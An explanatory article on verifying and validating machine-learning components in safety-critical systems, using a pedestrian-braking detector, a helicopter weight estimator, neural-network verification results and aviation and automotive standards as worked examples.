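| Review | Engineers read the requirement and the formula | They can read the labels, but the weights mean nothing to them |
| Traceability | Each line of code answers a requirement | No weight belongs to a particular requirement |
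| Static analysis | Finds numbers that could overflow | Finds faults in the code that runs the network, but not in what it learned |
| Testing | The formula gives the expected result | A person's label gives the expected result |
| Coverage | Shows which code the tests missed | A single image runs nearly all the code |
| Proof | Covers every speed and gap | Needs a specification, and only partial ones exist |

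Code coverage loses the most usefulness, because the network does the same multiplications for every image. One photograph of an empty road can therefore exercise almost every statement in the program.

### Examples stand in for the specification

The engineers instead have a collection of images with the right answers attached. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes such a dataset as an "enumerated" version of the specification, to some extent. Somebody therefore has to validate each image and its answer before training starts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further and treats the training data and settings as the source of most, if not all, of a learned component's detailed requirements.

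*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the test data as the requirement and the training data as the design. This fits the V-model quite well, because the test data define what the detector has to achieve, and the developers can change the training data freely to help achieve it.

Every label is then a small decision about the requirement. Suppose some labellers call a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian and others a cyclist. If 3% of the images show this and the labellers split evenly, even a detector that never makes a mistake will disagree with 1.5% of the labels. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports that people usually label driving data by hand, sometimes through crowd-working platforms, and that vague instructions make the software harder to verify. The labelling instructions are about the closest thing the detector has to a written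 requirement, so they should get the same review.

Traceability is still possible for learned components, but in a weaker form. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) treats the datasets for an aviation system as high-level software requirements. The developers tagged each data file with the written data requirements it addresses, then used a table of these links and a chart of the counts to look for gaps. For the braking system, a data requirement might specify 500 pedestrians in the rain at night, and the chart might show that the dataset has only 12.

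However, the links end at the images. A reviewer can find a line of ordinary code that serves no requirement, but can't tell from the code whether the detector has learned to respond to umbrellas instead of people.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, worked through these problems for a system much like this one, a pedestrian emergency brake with a learned detector that runs in a simulator. They derived the data requirements from the safety requirements. The safety argument was large even though they kept the operational domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) as small as they could. They also found that generating images in a simulator particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, those without a pedestrian. This is a serious limitation for a brake, because an object that nobody thought to include in the simulator may trigger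 a false alarm.

Data can also go out of date. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends adding new kinds of object to the data when they appear in the environment, and retraining. A detector trained only on photographs that predate electric scooters may not recognize people riding them.

### One test result, two readings

To have something to verify, the engineers write a substitute requirement, such as "the detector shall find at least 95% of the pedestrians in dataset T". T is a held-out test set, meaning the developers didn't train the network on its images. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* explains that the training images are unsuitable because training makes the network right about them by construction, as far as the network and the training method allow, so a good score on them is expected.

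Suppose T contains 10,000 pedestrians, 9,000 by day and 1,000 at night. The detector finds 8,820 of the daytime pedestrians (98%) and 780 of the nighttime ones (78%). That is 9,600 in total, or 96%, so the detector meets its requirement.

If the car meets half of its pedestrians at night, the detector will find only 88% of all pedestrians at the same detection rates. The engineers verified the detector correctly, but T did not represent road conditions well.

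Whether the test counts as verification or validation depends on what people conclude from the 9,600 detections. If they conclude that the detector meets its target on T, they have verified that claim and need no further evidence. If they conclude that it will find 96% of the pedestrians on the road, they also need to show that T represents the road, which is a validation question. If the requirement is reworded to say "95% of pedestrians in the operational domain", the question remains but becomes part of verification, where a team that treats verification as counting passes and failures could easily overlook it.

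A held-out test can be badly misleading when all the data share the same flaw. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some researchers trained networks to recognise the disease in chest scans, using scans of children as the healthy comparison. The networks learned to tell adults from children, and would have scored well on held-out scans from the same collection.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of traffic-sign networks with a smaller version of the same problem. One network trained on German signs classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian images and 81.5% of Chinese ones. Its makers had removed the foreign signs with no German equivalent, so unfamiliar types of sign can't explain the drop.

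How different training and test data must be depends on the intended use. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector whose developers deliberately trained it on every runway where it would be used. A detector that works only on certain runways would normally count as overfitted, meaning too closely tied to its training examples. Here that is reasonable, as long as the aircraft uses only those runways.

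The same detector illustrates how little a test set can show about rare failures. Its target was at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, but the developers held out only about 3,600 of roughly 36,000 images for testing. Even if each of these came from a separate approach and the detector got them all right, the earlier calculation for failure-free demands would support a claim of at most about one failure in 1,200 approaches.

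The miss rate per image also differs from the miss rate per pedestrian. At 20 m/s, a camera that takes ten images a second takes one every 2 metres. If the detector misses a person in 4% of images and the misses are independent, it will miss the same person five times in a row about once in ten million times. But if it misses people in dark coats, it may miss the same person in every image until the car hits them. Both kinds of detector could score 96% on T. Borg and colleagues tested the whole braking system in the simulator as well as the detector on its own, because many safety problems don't show up in the detector's results.

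### What a "validation set" is for

Machine-learning developers usually hold back another set of images, which they call the validation set. They use it to compare versions of the network, decide when to stop training and choose the score at which the software reports a pedestrian. In safety engineering, this is development work rather than validation, because the images normally come from the same collection as the training data and have the same gaps.

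When developers use a validation set to choose between models, the winning score tends to overestimate the chosen model's performance. Suppose they train 20 versions of a pedestrian detector, each of which would find 95% of pedestrians in the long run, and test them on a validation set with 500 pedestrians. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best one will typically score nearly 97% by luck. The developers will pick that version, but they should still expect it to find 95% of pedestrians in new images.

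| Data | What people use it for | In safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Adjusting the weights | Development |
| Validation set | Choosing between versions and settings | Development |
| Held-out test set | Estimating the chosen version's performance | Verification of the substitute requirement |
| New data from the intended roads | Finding out whether the earlier data were representative | Validation |

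The confusion can appear within a single document. *Formal and Practical Elements* is about certifying aircraft systems, where validation means checking the requirements, but it lists 4,067 runway images under "Validation" in the machine-learning sense. Borg and colleagues avoid the word for their datasets, which they call development data, internal test data and verification data.

A test set can also become a validation set while still being called a test set. If the detector fails on T, and the developers retrain it and retest it on T until it passes, they have used T to choose a version. The runway detector's developers had no access to the test set during training, which guarded against this.

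When developers use the validation set to choose the score needed to report a pedestrian, they are making a decision that belongs to validation in the safety sense. With a lower score, the car will miss fewer people but brake more often when it doesn't need to, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth one detected pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found that the formula they used to pick the best network contained essential trade-offs of this kind, and concluded that the whole project team has to agree on it. Otherwise, a programmer tuning the network may make a decision about public safety alone.

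### Proving that a small change makes no difference

Engineers can prove some things about a network without defining a pedestrian. The usual choice is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. If f is the network, x is the original image and ε is the largest change allowed, then for every image x′

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) explains that researchers have focused on this property because it still makes sense for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical.

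Take a toy network that looks at only two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For the image (0.9, 0.3), the score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network detects a pedestrian. The engineers want to know whether it would still detect one if each pixel changed by up to 0.1.

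A quick method, called interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.0, and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. x₁ − x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between 0 and 0.4.
3. Neither can be negative, so ReLU doesn't change them. The score is between 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1.

The lower bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the network can't fail. It also doesn't show that the network can fail, because no image gives a score of −0.1. The method minimizes the two parts of the score separately, using x₂ = 0.4 for the first and x₂ = 0.2 for the second, even though x₂ is the same pixel in both.

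An exact analysis keeps the two parts together. Since ReLU changes neither of them, the score is

(x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5 = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.5

The score reaches its minimum of 0.1 when both pixels are as dark as possible, at (0.8, 0.2). It therefore stays positive for every allowed change, including untested ones.

If each pixel can change by 0.2, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 may be negative, so the analysis has to consider both the case where the second ReLU passes the number on and the case where it returns 0. In both cases the lowest score is −0.1, at (0.7, 0.3). This point is a counterexample, a real input for which the network no longer reports the pedestrian.

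Every ReLU that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combine fast bounds, tighter than the ones above, with a search that splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the network's answer is right. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about every image without one. The proof also covers only inputs close to one image, so engineers still have to choose which images to check, and those may be as unrepresentative as T was.

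Small changes in brightness are also a poor model of what happens on a road. If a man in a black coat takes half a step in front of a white van, some pixels go from nearly 0 to nearly 1, far outside the range the proof covers, even though a person would see almost no change. Someone would have to validate both the choice of ε and the decision to vary brightness against rain, dusk and dirty lenses.

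### How large a network can engineers verify?

The VNN-COMP competition gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Size | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
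|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 weights | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools can therefore verify some properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights. But a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 problems allowed changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The traffic-sign networks are roughly a hundred times smaller, yet no tool proved any of their properties, mostly because the properties were false.

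The aircraft networks are an exception to the difficulty with specifications because they receive five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and recommend a turn. Engineers can therefore write requirements for whole ranges of real situations, not just for inputs close to one example, which they can't do when the input is a camera image.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this training reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verification tool could also prove that no brightness change of up to 2/255 would alter the correct answer. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, classified only 57.2% of the images correctly and was provably stable for 35.5%. Whether easier verification justifies the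 lost accuracy depends on what the network is for.

Verifiers contain bugs too. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth, one from the winner, and none from Vibecheck, which came a close second with 3,108 problems settled. Vibecheck's makers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, a newer type of network, compared with 123 for the winner. A false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, though, because the problem setters had removed most of the problems with counterexamples.

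### Between the camera and the network

A proof about a network covers the numbers that enter it. These are rarely the camera's raw output, because software usually rescales an image first to match the training images. Alberti and colleagues point out that this rescaling happens outside the network, so the specification that a tool checks may not include it.

Suppose the software subtracts 0.5 from each pixel's brightness and divides the result by 0.25. A change of 0.1 in the toy network's input then corresponds to a change of only 0.025 at the camera. To cover changes of 0.1 at the camera, the engineers would have to prove the property for changes of 0.4 at the network, and it already fails at 0.2. The original proof is correct, but it covers much smaller changes than the engineers intended. The same sort of fault occurred when the sensor sent kilometres per hour to software designed for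 metres per second.

Most tools also analyse the network using exact real numbers, while a computer runs it with rounded ones. A margin of 0.1 is easily large enough to cover the rounding error, but a margin of a millionth might not be. The competition's organisers had to settle on one version of the software that runs the networks, because a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how the computer rounds.

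CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, lets engineers describe the rescaling as part of the specification. It then adds these steps to the network and passes the combined problem to one of nine existing verifiers. It can also handle properties of several networks at once, which the competition's standard format couldn't express until a new version came out in 2026. One of their examples requires two networks' outputs to differ by no more than 0.125 for every valid input. This could be useful when a supplier updates its detector, because engineers can show that the new version behaves almost like the old one without having to define a pedestrian. However, the new version may have the old one's faults, and CAISAR can't include a rescaling step that engineers forget to describe.

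### Measuring whether the assumptions hold

Another approach accepts that the detector will make mistakes, measures how often it makes them and works out what they do to the car. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this in three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** They divide the system's possible states into small tiles and count how often the vision software gives each answer in each tile. They then replace each frequency with a confidence interval.
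2. **Verification.** A program called a probabilistic model checker looks for the worst frequencies within those intervals and calculates the lowest probability that the system does what it should.
3. **Validation.** They collect new data where the system will work, and calculate the probability that the true frequencies there lie within the intervals.

For the braking system, suppose the detector finds 188 of 200 pedestrians at 30 metres. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 90% to 97%, so the model checker might use 90%. In a rainy city, the detector finds only 160 of 200. The true rate there is almost certainly below 90%, so the safety calculation no longer applies. In Jackson's scheme, the intervals are part of W, and the third step gives a probability that W is true.

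The result is a level of confidence in a probability of success. For example, the engineers can say they are 70% confident that the system will succeed at least 69% of the time.

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. Artificial noise replaced the camera. They used 576 tiles with 200 observations each, and the model checker guaranteed success rates of 69% to 84%, depending on where the vehicle started. With four new datasets from the original environment, the validation step gave confidences of 65% to 78%. They then created ten altered environments by adding a constant error to the estimates. The vehicle succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of its runs in these environments, and the validation step gave a confidence of zero for all ten.

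This is a clean separation, but the researchers had left out the smaller errors because they couldn't be sure whether those environments still fitted the model, and those are the cases where engineers would most need help. The confidence figure is also the median over all the tiles, so nearly half of them could fit much worse. A detector that fails only when a pedestrian is very close might still get a good median. Peper and colleagues say their formal guarantee for new environments applies to their most conservative method, which would use the worst tile.

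In their other experiment, a network estimated the position of a small simulated car from noisy pictures while the car tried to climb a hill. The model checker guaranteed at least a 99.91% chance of reaching the top from two starting states. In both, the car was already near the top and moving quickly towards it.

The guarantees also depend heavily on the model. In one test, halving the tile width raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, although the vehicle hadn't changed. A low figure may therefore mean only that the tiles are too coarse. Smaller tiles need more data and computing time, which the researchers call the method's most obvious limitation.

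All these probabilities are far weaker than the failure rates that aircraft makers aim for. The method's main advance is reporting the answers to the two questions separately. A manager who sees "99% safe, with 0% confidence that this applies here" is unlikely to conclude that the system is safe.

### Does the distinction survive?

Some people think the distinction between verification and validation collapses for learned components. *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (El-Soufi and Fleischmann, 2020), a set of course slides, presents one basis for this view, that an AI model is itself a specification. Training would then be a way of discovering requirements, and a network that runs correctly but gives a wrong answer would be a wrong specification. Verification would mean only checking that the computer runs the network properly, and all the interesting questions would belong to validation.

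The line between verification and validation does blur to some extent for a car's learned detector, because much of the detector's requirement consists of labels. A person who labels a scooter rider is deciding what the car should stop for. A single percentage score on a test set therefore combines the network's mistakes with the labellers' mistakes.

Missing 220 of the 1,000 pedestrians at night is plainly an error, but it would not count as one if the network were its own specification. The engineers can tell it is an error because people labelled the images, imperfectly but independently of the network.

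The other position is that the distinction still holds but now depends on the data. Engineers verify the network against the data and validate the data against conditions on the road. Two detectors that both fail at night may therefore need different remedies. If T includes enough pedestrians at night, the test reveals the problem and the developers can retrain the network. If T includes none, the detector passes, and somebody who knows when people walk along those roads has to notice the omission, much as the brake engineer read "8 m/s²" and asked about rain.

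This position seems closer to the truth, but data are a weaker specification than a formula. The formula for stopping distance gives an answer for every speed, while ten thousand labelled images give answers only for those images. Even if people validate every one of them, the engineers have to assume that the images the car encounters later will be similar. They need that assumption to verify any claim about the operational domain, and they can justify it only by observing actual road conditions. Neither verification nor validation can therefore be finished without the other. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) says that developers still lack a systematic process for linking the requirements of learned systems to what people need.

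Until they have one, the supplier can at least report the day and night results separately, and say where and when it collected the images. Someone planning to use the car in a northern city in winter could then calculate the 88% themselves.

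## How standards assign the two for learned components and general-purpose models

The supplier of the pedestrian detector also has to decide which checks to make, in what order, and who must approve the results. At least five documents offer a procedure for this. They recommend much the same work under different names, so checking a set of images is called verification in one and validation in another.

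Two of the five documents come from aviation. EASA, the European regulator, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are drafting a standard called ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324. Two more documents cover road vehicles. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards in cars that work as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses artificial intelligence. The fifth is AMLAS, a method that University of York researchers published in 2021 for building a safety argument about a learned component.

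| Document | Requirements on data | Checks before training | Checks after training | What it calls validation | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness, representativeness and independence | The data, against those requirements | The trained model, then the same model on its final computer | Mainly experts' review of the requirements and the operational domain | How to show that data are complete |
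| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Quality requirements, set at system level | The data, against those requirements | The trained model, then the software that runs it | Mainly the requirements, under existing aviation guidelines | The most critical functions, and models that keep learning |
| ISO 21448 | Mostly indirect, through the scenarios a car must handle | Hazards and the conditions that trigger them | The car, in known hazardous scenarios | The search for unknown hazardous scenarios | How many are left |
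| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements derived from a safety analysis of the dataset | The dataset, against those requirements | The AI system, against its safety requirements | The dataset and the system, against their intended use | How much evidence is enough |
| AMLAS | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | The requirements and the data | The model, on data its developers haven't seen | The checks before training | Whether the argument convinces an outsider |

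### Two Vs make a W

EASA's process is W-shaped because it joins two Vs. For the pedestrian detector, it would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the conditions in which the detector has to work and write its requirements, including those on data. Specialists validate both.
2. The engineers collect and label images, and verify them against the data requirements.
3. They train several versions of the detector and choose one.
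4. They verify that version on a held-out test set, which completes the first V.
5. They convert it to run on the vehicle's computer.
6. They check that the conversion has done no harm, repeat the test, and then test the detector together with the camera and the rest of the system.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator (2025)*, which covers the same W in ED-324, assigns design and validation to the first V and implementation and verification to the second. This division does not fully fit EASA's version, where engineers verify both the data and the trained model in the first V.

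EASA says much less about validation. It considers traditional methods sufficient for validating requirements and expects specialists to review whether the operating conditions are correct and complete. Near the end of the process, engineers must also confirm that the operational domain was appropriate. EASA classifies this check as "data verification", although it concerns the intended use.

To check whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing each operating condition into bands and counting the examples in every combination. With 14 conditions and ten bands each, there are 100 trillion combinations, so most will be empty. EASA's later checks of the model's performance only require the data to cover every pair of conditions. That is 91 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 9,100, which is feasible. But a test set could cover every pair and still have no image of a pedestrian in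 a dark coat at night in the rain.

EASA also asks developers for a limit on how much worse the model could do in service than in development. One classic formula gives

gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The complexity of the model family, d, is the largest number of examples that its models could label in every possible way. If d is a million, 100 million training images guarantee only that the error rate will rise by less than 23 percentage points. Lowering the limit to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often useless for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

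Developers can instead use a large test set, in which case the model's complexity doesn't matter. With 10,000 independent test images, they can be 99% confident that the measured error rate is within 1.6 percentage points of the true one. Both calculations assume, as any held-out test does, that the images in service will resemble those in development.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation (2025)* reports two objections to the W: developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all. The first is weak, since engineers also use experiments to learn how well brakes grip. The second is more serious, because a developer can't comply with an objective that nobody can check.

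#### What the aviation standard leaves out

ED-324 exists because older standards assume that people can trace each piece of a design to a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* describes the change as a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The drafters responded by limiting the first edition's scope. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first edition applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes software above level C, which rules out functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

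The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Like DO-178C's equation of safety with correctness, this definition is acceptable only if somebody has validated the thresholds. If a detector meets its threshold by finding 95% of pedestrians, but most of those it misses are in wheelchairs, the threshold was badly chosen.

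Neither aviation document is final. The first ballot on ED-324 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but engineers who applied the draft that August still described its development as ongoing. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of June 2027 for the standard's supporting information.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that work with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The agency is also turning its guidance into regulation. It proposed general specifications in November 2025, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to each branch of aviation in 2026.

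### Estimating a helicopter's weight

A helicopter has no sensor that weighs it in flight, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and the total is deliberately pessimistic. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, trained a neural network to estimate the weight at takeoff and developed it using the W-shaped learning assurance process. The network receives 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each taken 25 times over about 12 seconds. A better estimate could improve warnings about terrain and help mechanics decide when to replace parts.

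The engineers could not specify the right output for each input, so they wrote statistical requirements for accuracy. The remaining requirements are more conventional:

| Requirement | Limit | What engineers compare the output with |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Under 3% of the maximum takeoff weight | Known weights in the test set |
| Variation in weight that the model explains (R²) | Over 80% | Known weights in the test set |
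| Reliability of those two figures | At least 99% probability that the true figure is within 5% of the measured one | All data in the operational domain |
| Stability | The smallest possible change in the inputs moves the output by less than a thousandth of its range | The model's own output |
| Range | No step of the calculation exceeds its limits | The specified ranges |
| Faithful copy | Identical output | The model as trained |
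| Speed | Under 1 millisecond | A clock |

The team treated the requirements on the learned component as ordinary high-level software requirements, and from that point could largely follow DO-178C. They verified the requirements on existing aircraft computers, with two different processors and compilers, and concluded that the implementation was suitable for critical functions such as on-board alerts.

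This is careful verification, but the accuracy requirements allow rare but large errors. Suppose a hypothetical helicopter has a maximum takeoff weight of 5,000 kg, and its actual weights have a standard deviation of 500 kg. If the model is exactly right on 97 of every 100 takeoffs and wrong by 1,200 kg on the other three, its average error is 36 kg, well below the 150 kg limit, and R² is about 83%. The model passes, although a pilot on one of those three takeoffs could get a dangerously wrong terrain warning.

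The reliability requirement helps a little. If the model's errors followed a bell curve, about 1,500 takeoffs would be enough to establish the average error that precisely. For the model with rare large errors, it would take about 86,000. The team would then know the average error accurately, but the model would still pass.

The definition of the "operational population" also has a gap. Valot and colleagues define it as the set of all possible data within the stated ranges, but the average error over that set is undefined until someone specifies how common each possibility is. If the test data come mostly from flights near sea level and a customer operates in the mountains, the customer's average error may be quite different from the test average even if every flight is within the permitted ranges.

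The system is supposed to have a separate model that recognises unfamiliar data and would warn of a validation failure. That model learns without labelled examples, so it is outside the scope of ED-324 and there is no agreed procedure for verifying it.

The engineers stored the network's weights in a separate data file so that they can retrain it without changing the code, but a new file can change every estimate. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) illustrates the danger with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when the security company distributed a faulty configuration file and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. In Shaw's paraphrase of CrowdStrike's first analysis, the company had validated the code in February and released only data that night. The helicopter's network needs new accuracy tests for each new set of weights, even if the code has not changed.

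### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones.

The 2019 preliminary version of ISO 21448 called the evaluation of known hazardous scenarios verification and the evaluation of unknown ones validation. This differs from Boehm's distinction. Before the brake engineer mentions rain, a wet road is an unknown hazardous scenario, and discovering it is validation. Once the team has listed it and written a test, braking on a wet track is verification. The 2022 edition avoids the conflict with Boehm's terms by calling the tasks the evaluation of known and unknown scenarios.

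Developers can estimate how often they will meet a scenario that nobody has thought of, even though they can't count such scenarios. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose test cars record 200 hazardous encounters, and 30 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is then about 30 in 200, or 15%. The estimate holds only for the roads and seasons in which the cars drove, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

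ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, which ISO 21448 mostly leaves out. It gives a dataset a life cycle much like a component's, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification and validation. For example, a team might ask what could happen if the dataset contained no wheelchair users, and use the answer to set a requirement for a minimum number. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before the experts have agreed on a full standard.

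AMLAS is mainly a way of organising an argument, in six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and a written argument for why it is enough. They validate the requirements and the data before training, then verify the model on data that its developers haven't seen. EASA mainly calls the data check verification, but the work is similar, since someone still has to ask whether the images meet the data requirements and whether those requirements suit the road.

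Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS in full for their pedestrian-braking system and published the complete safety case, which makes the project a useful model for other teams. The helicopter project is stronger evidence that a method can work in industry, because it used data from Airbus's in-service fleet and real aircraft computers, while the pedestrian-braking system was simulated.

### Models with no single intended use

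All five documents assume that somebody can state what the component is for. That assumption may not hold for a general-purpose language model, which can be used to draft letters as well as to debug brake software.

The EU's AI Act deals with this through separate rules. An ordinary AI system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents, helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk and whether its training data are representative enough. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For aviation, EASA has proposed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

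Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce any large-scale risks. These duties apply even if a model has no single intended purpose. A company that adapts a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of the resulting system. It is then responsible for validating the system for that purpose, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

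Under EASA's rules for bought-in models, an aircraft maker that uses only some of a model's functions should identify the others and deactivate them. This could be awkward with a language model. In ordinary software, programmers might remove a menu or a module, but a language model's ability to write poetry isn't in a separate part that anyone could switch off, because the same weights contribute to everything the model does.

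EASA's more practical rule is that a tool may not need approval if people fully and independently verify its output. A language model could therefore write the braking function if engineers checked it properly. The rule is less helpful when a model summarises 5,000 incident reports, because checking that the summary omits nothing important requires reading the reports.

#### An older use of the two words

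Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark applied the two questions to AI in 2015, before any of these documents existed. Their *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* defines verification as proving that a system has certain formal properties. It calls the other question "validity" and defines it as ensuring that a system meeting its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences.

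Their "validity" doesn't depend on an intended use, which suits general-purpose models, but it is also much harder to establish because the list of unwanted consequences has no obvious end. They noted that designers of AI systems often know only part of the environment in which the system will act. They suggested that it may therefore be more practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the information it has. For the braking software, this would mean verifying that it brakes correctly for the grip it has estimated, without verifying the estimate itself.

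### What a system card can show

Developers usually publish test results for a new language model in a report called a system card. These include results from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and from red-team exercises, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Many developers also have a safety framework, a document that sets danger thresholds and the precautions to take when a model reaches them. The table sorts four statements from an invented system card.

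| Statement | What it verifies | What validation would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered 94% of 1,000 engineering questions correctly | Its score on those questions | The questions resemble the work people will give it |
| It refused 99.5% of 2,000 harmful requests | Its refusal rate on that list | Real attackers ask for similar things in similar ways |
| Twenty testers failed to obtain dangerous instructions in two weeks | Little, unless they had agreed on a pass mark | The testers were as skilled and patient as real attackers |
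| It scored below the danger threshold in the safety framework | Compliance with the framework | A model below that threshold is not dangerous |

The 99.5% figure in the second statement applies to single requests. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether 99.5% is good enough depends on what the attacker could do with one success.

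A red-team exercise is the closest of these to validation, provided the testers look for problems that nobody has listed. For aviation models, EASA similarly requires test cases that are not based on the requirements but could still upset the model. Many exercises are narrower. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as a way to probe for known failure modes. Testers who work through a list of known tricks are verifying that the model resists them.

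The safety framework is in some ways the most useful document for a model without a fixed purpose, because it specifies what the model must not help people do. Developers can analyse those hazards without knowing every legitimate use. But a company that sets the threshold, designs the test and reports the result has very little of the independence that the Air Force wanted in the 1960s. An outside group could repeat the test and verify the score, but it would also need the standing to object to the threshold.

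Good results also don't transfer automatically to a new use. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing defended a new subsystem on the 737 MAX by pointing to its success on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal accidents followed. A hospital that picks a language model because it scored well on exams is also relying on results from a different use.

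### Does machine learning break the V?

The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that machine learning conflicts with the V model, because machine learning is probabilistic and the V model relies on rigorous checks between one level and the next. The V model often spans several companies, each of which depends on precise specifications from the others. Shaw, who reports Koopman's argument from a seminar in April 2026, agrees that the statistical basis of language models can't support the firm assurances that safety engineers need.

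Engineers already use probabilities in safety work. Brake parts wear out at random, and aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is a probability. The helicopter team included statistical requirements in a W-shaped development process without apparent difficulty.

Koopman's argument is stronger when components have to work together. Suppose one supplier's camera and another's radar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times. But if all the misses happen in heavy rain, where the car meets 2% of its pedestrians and each sensor misses half of them, both will miss one pedestrian in 200, even if their misses in the rain are independent of each other. Each supplier has met its specification, but both sensors miss the same pedestrian 50 times as often as the carmaker calculated by assuming independence.

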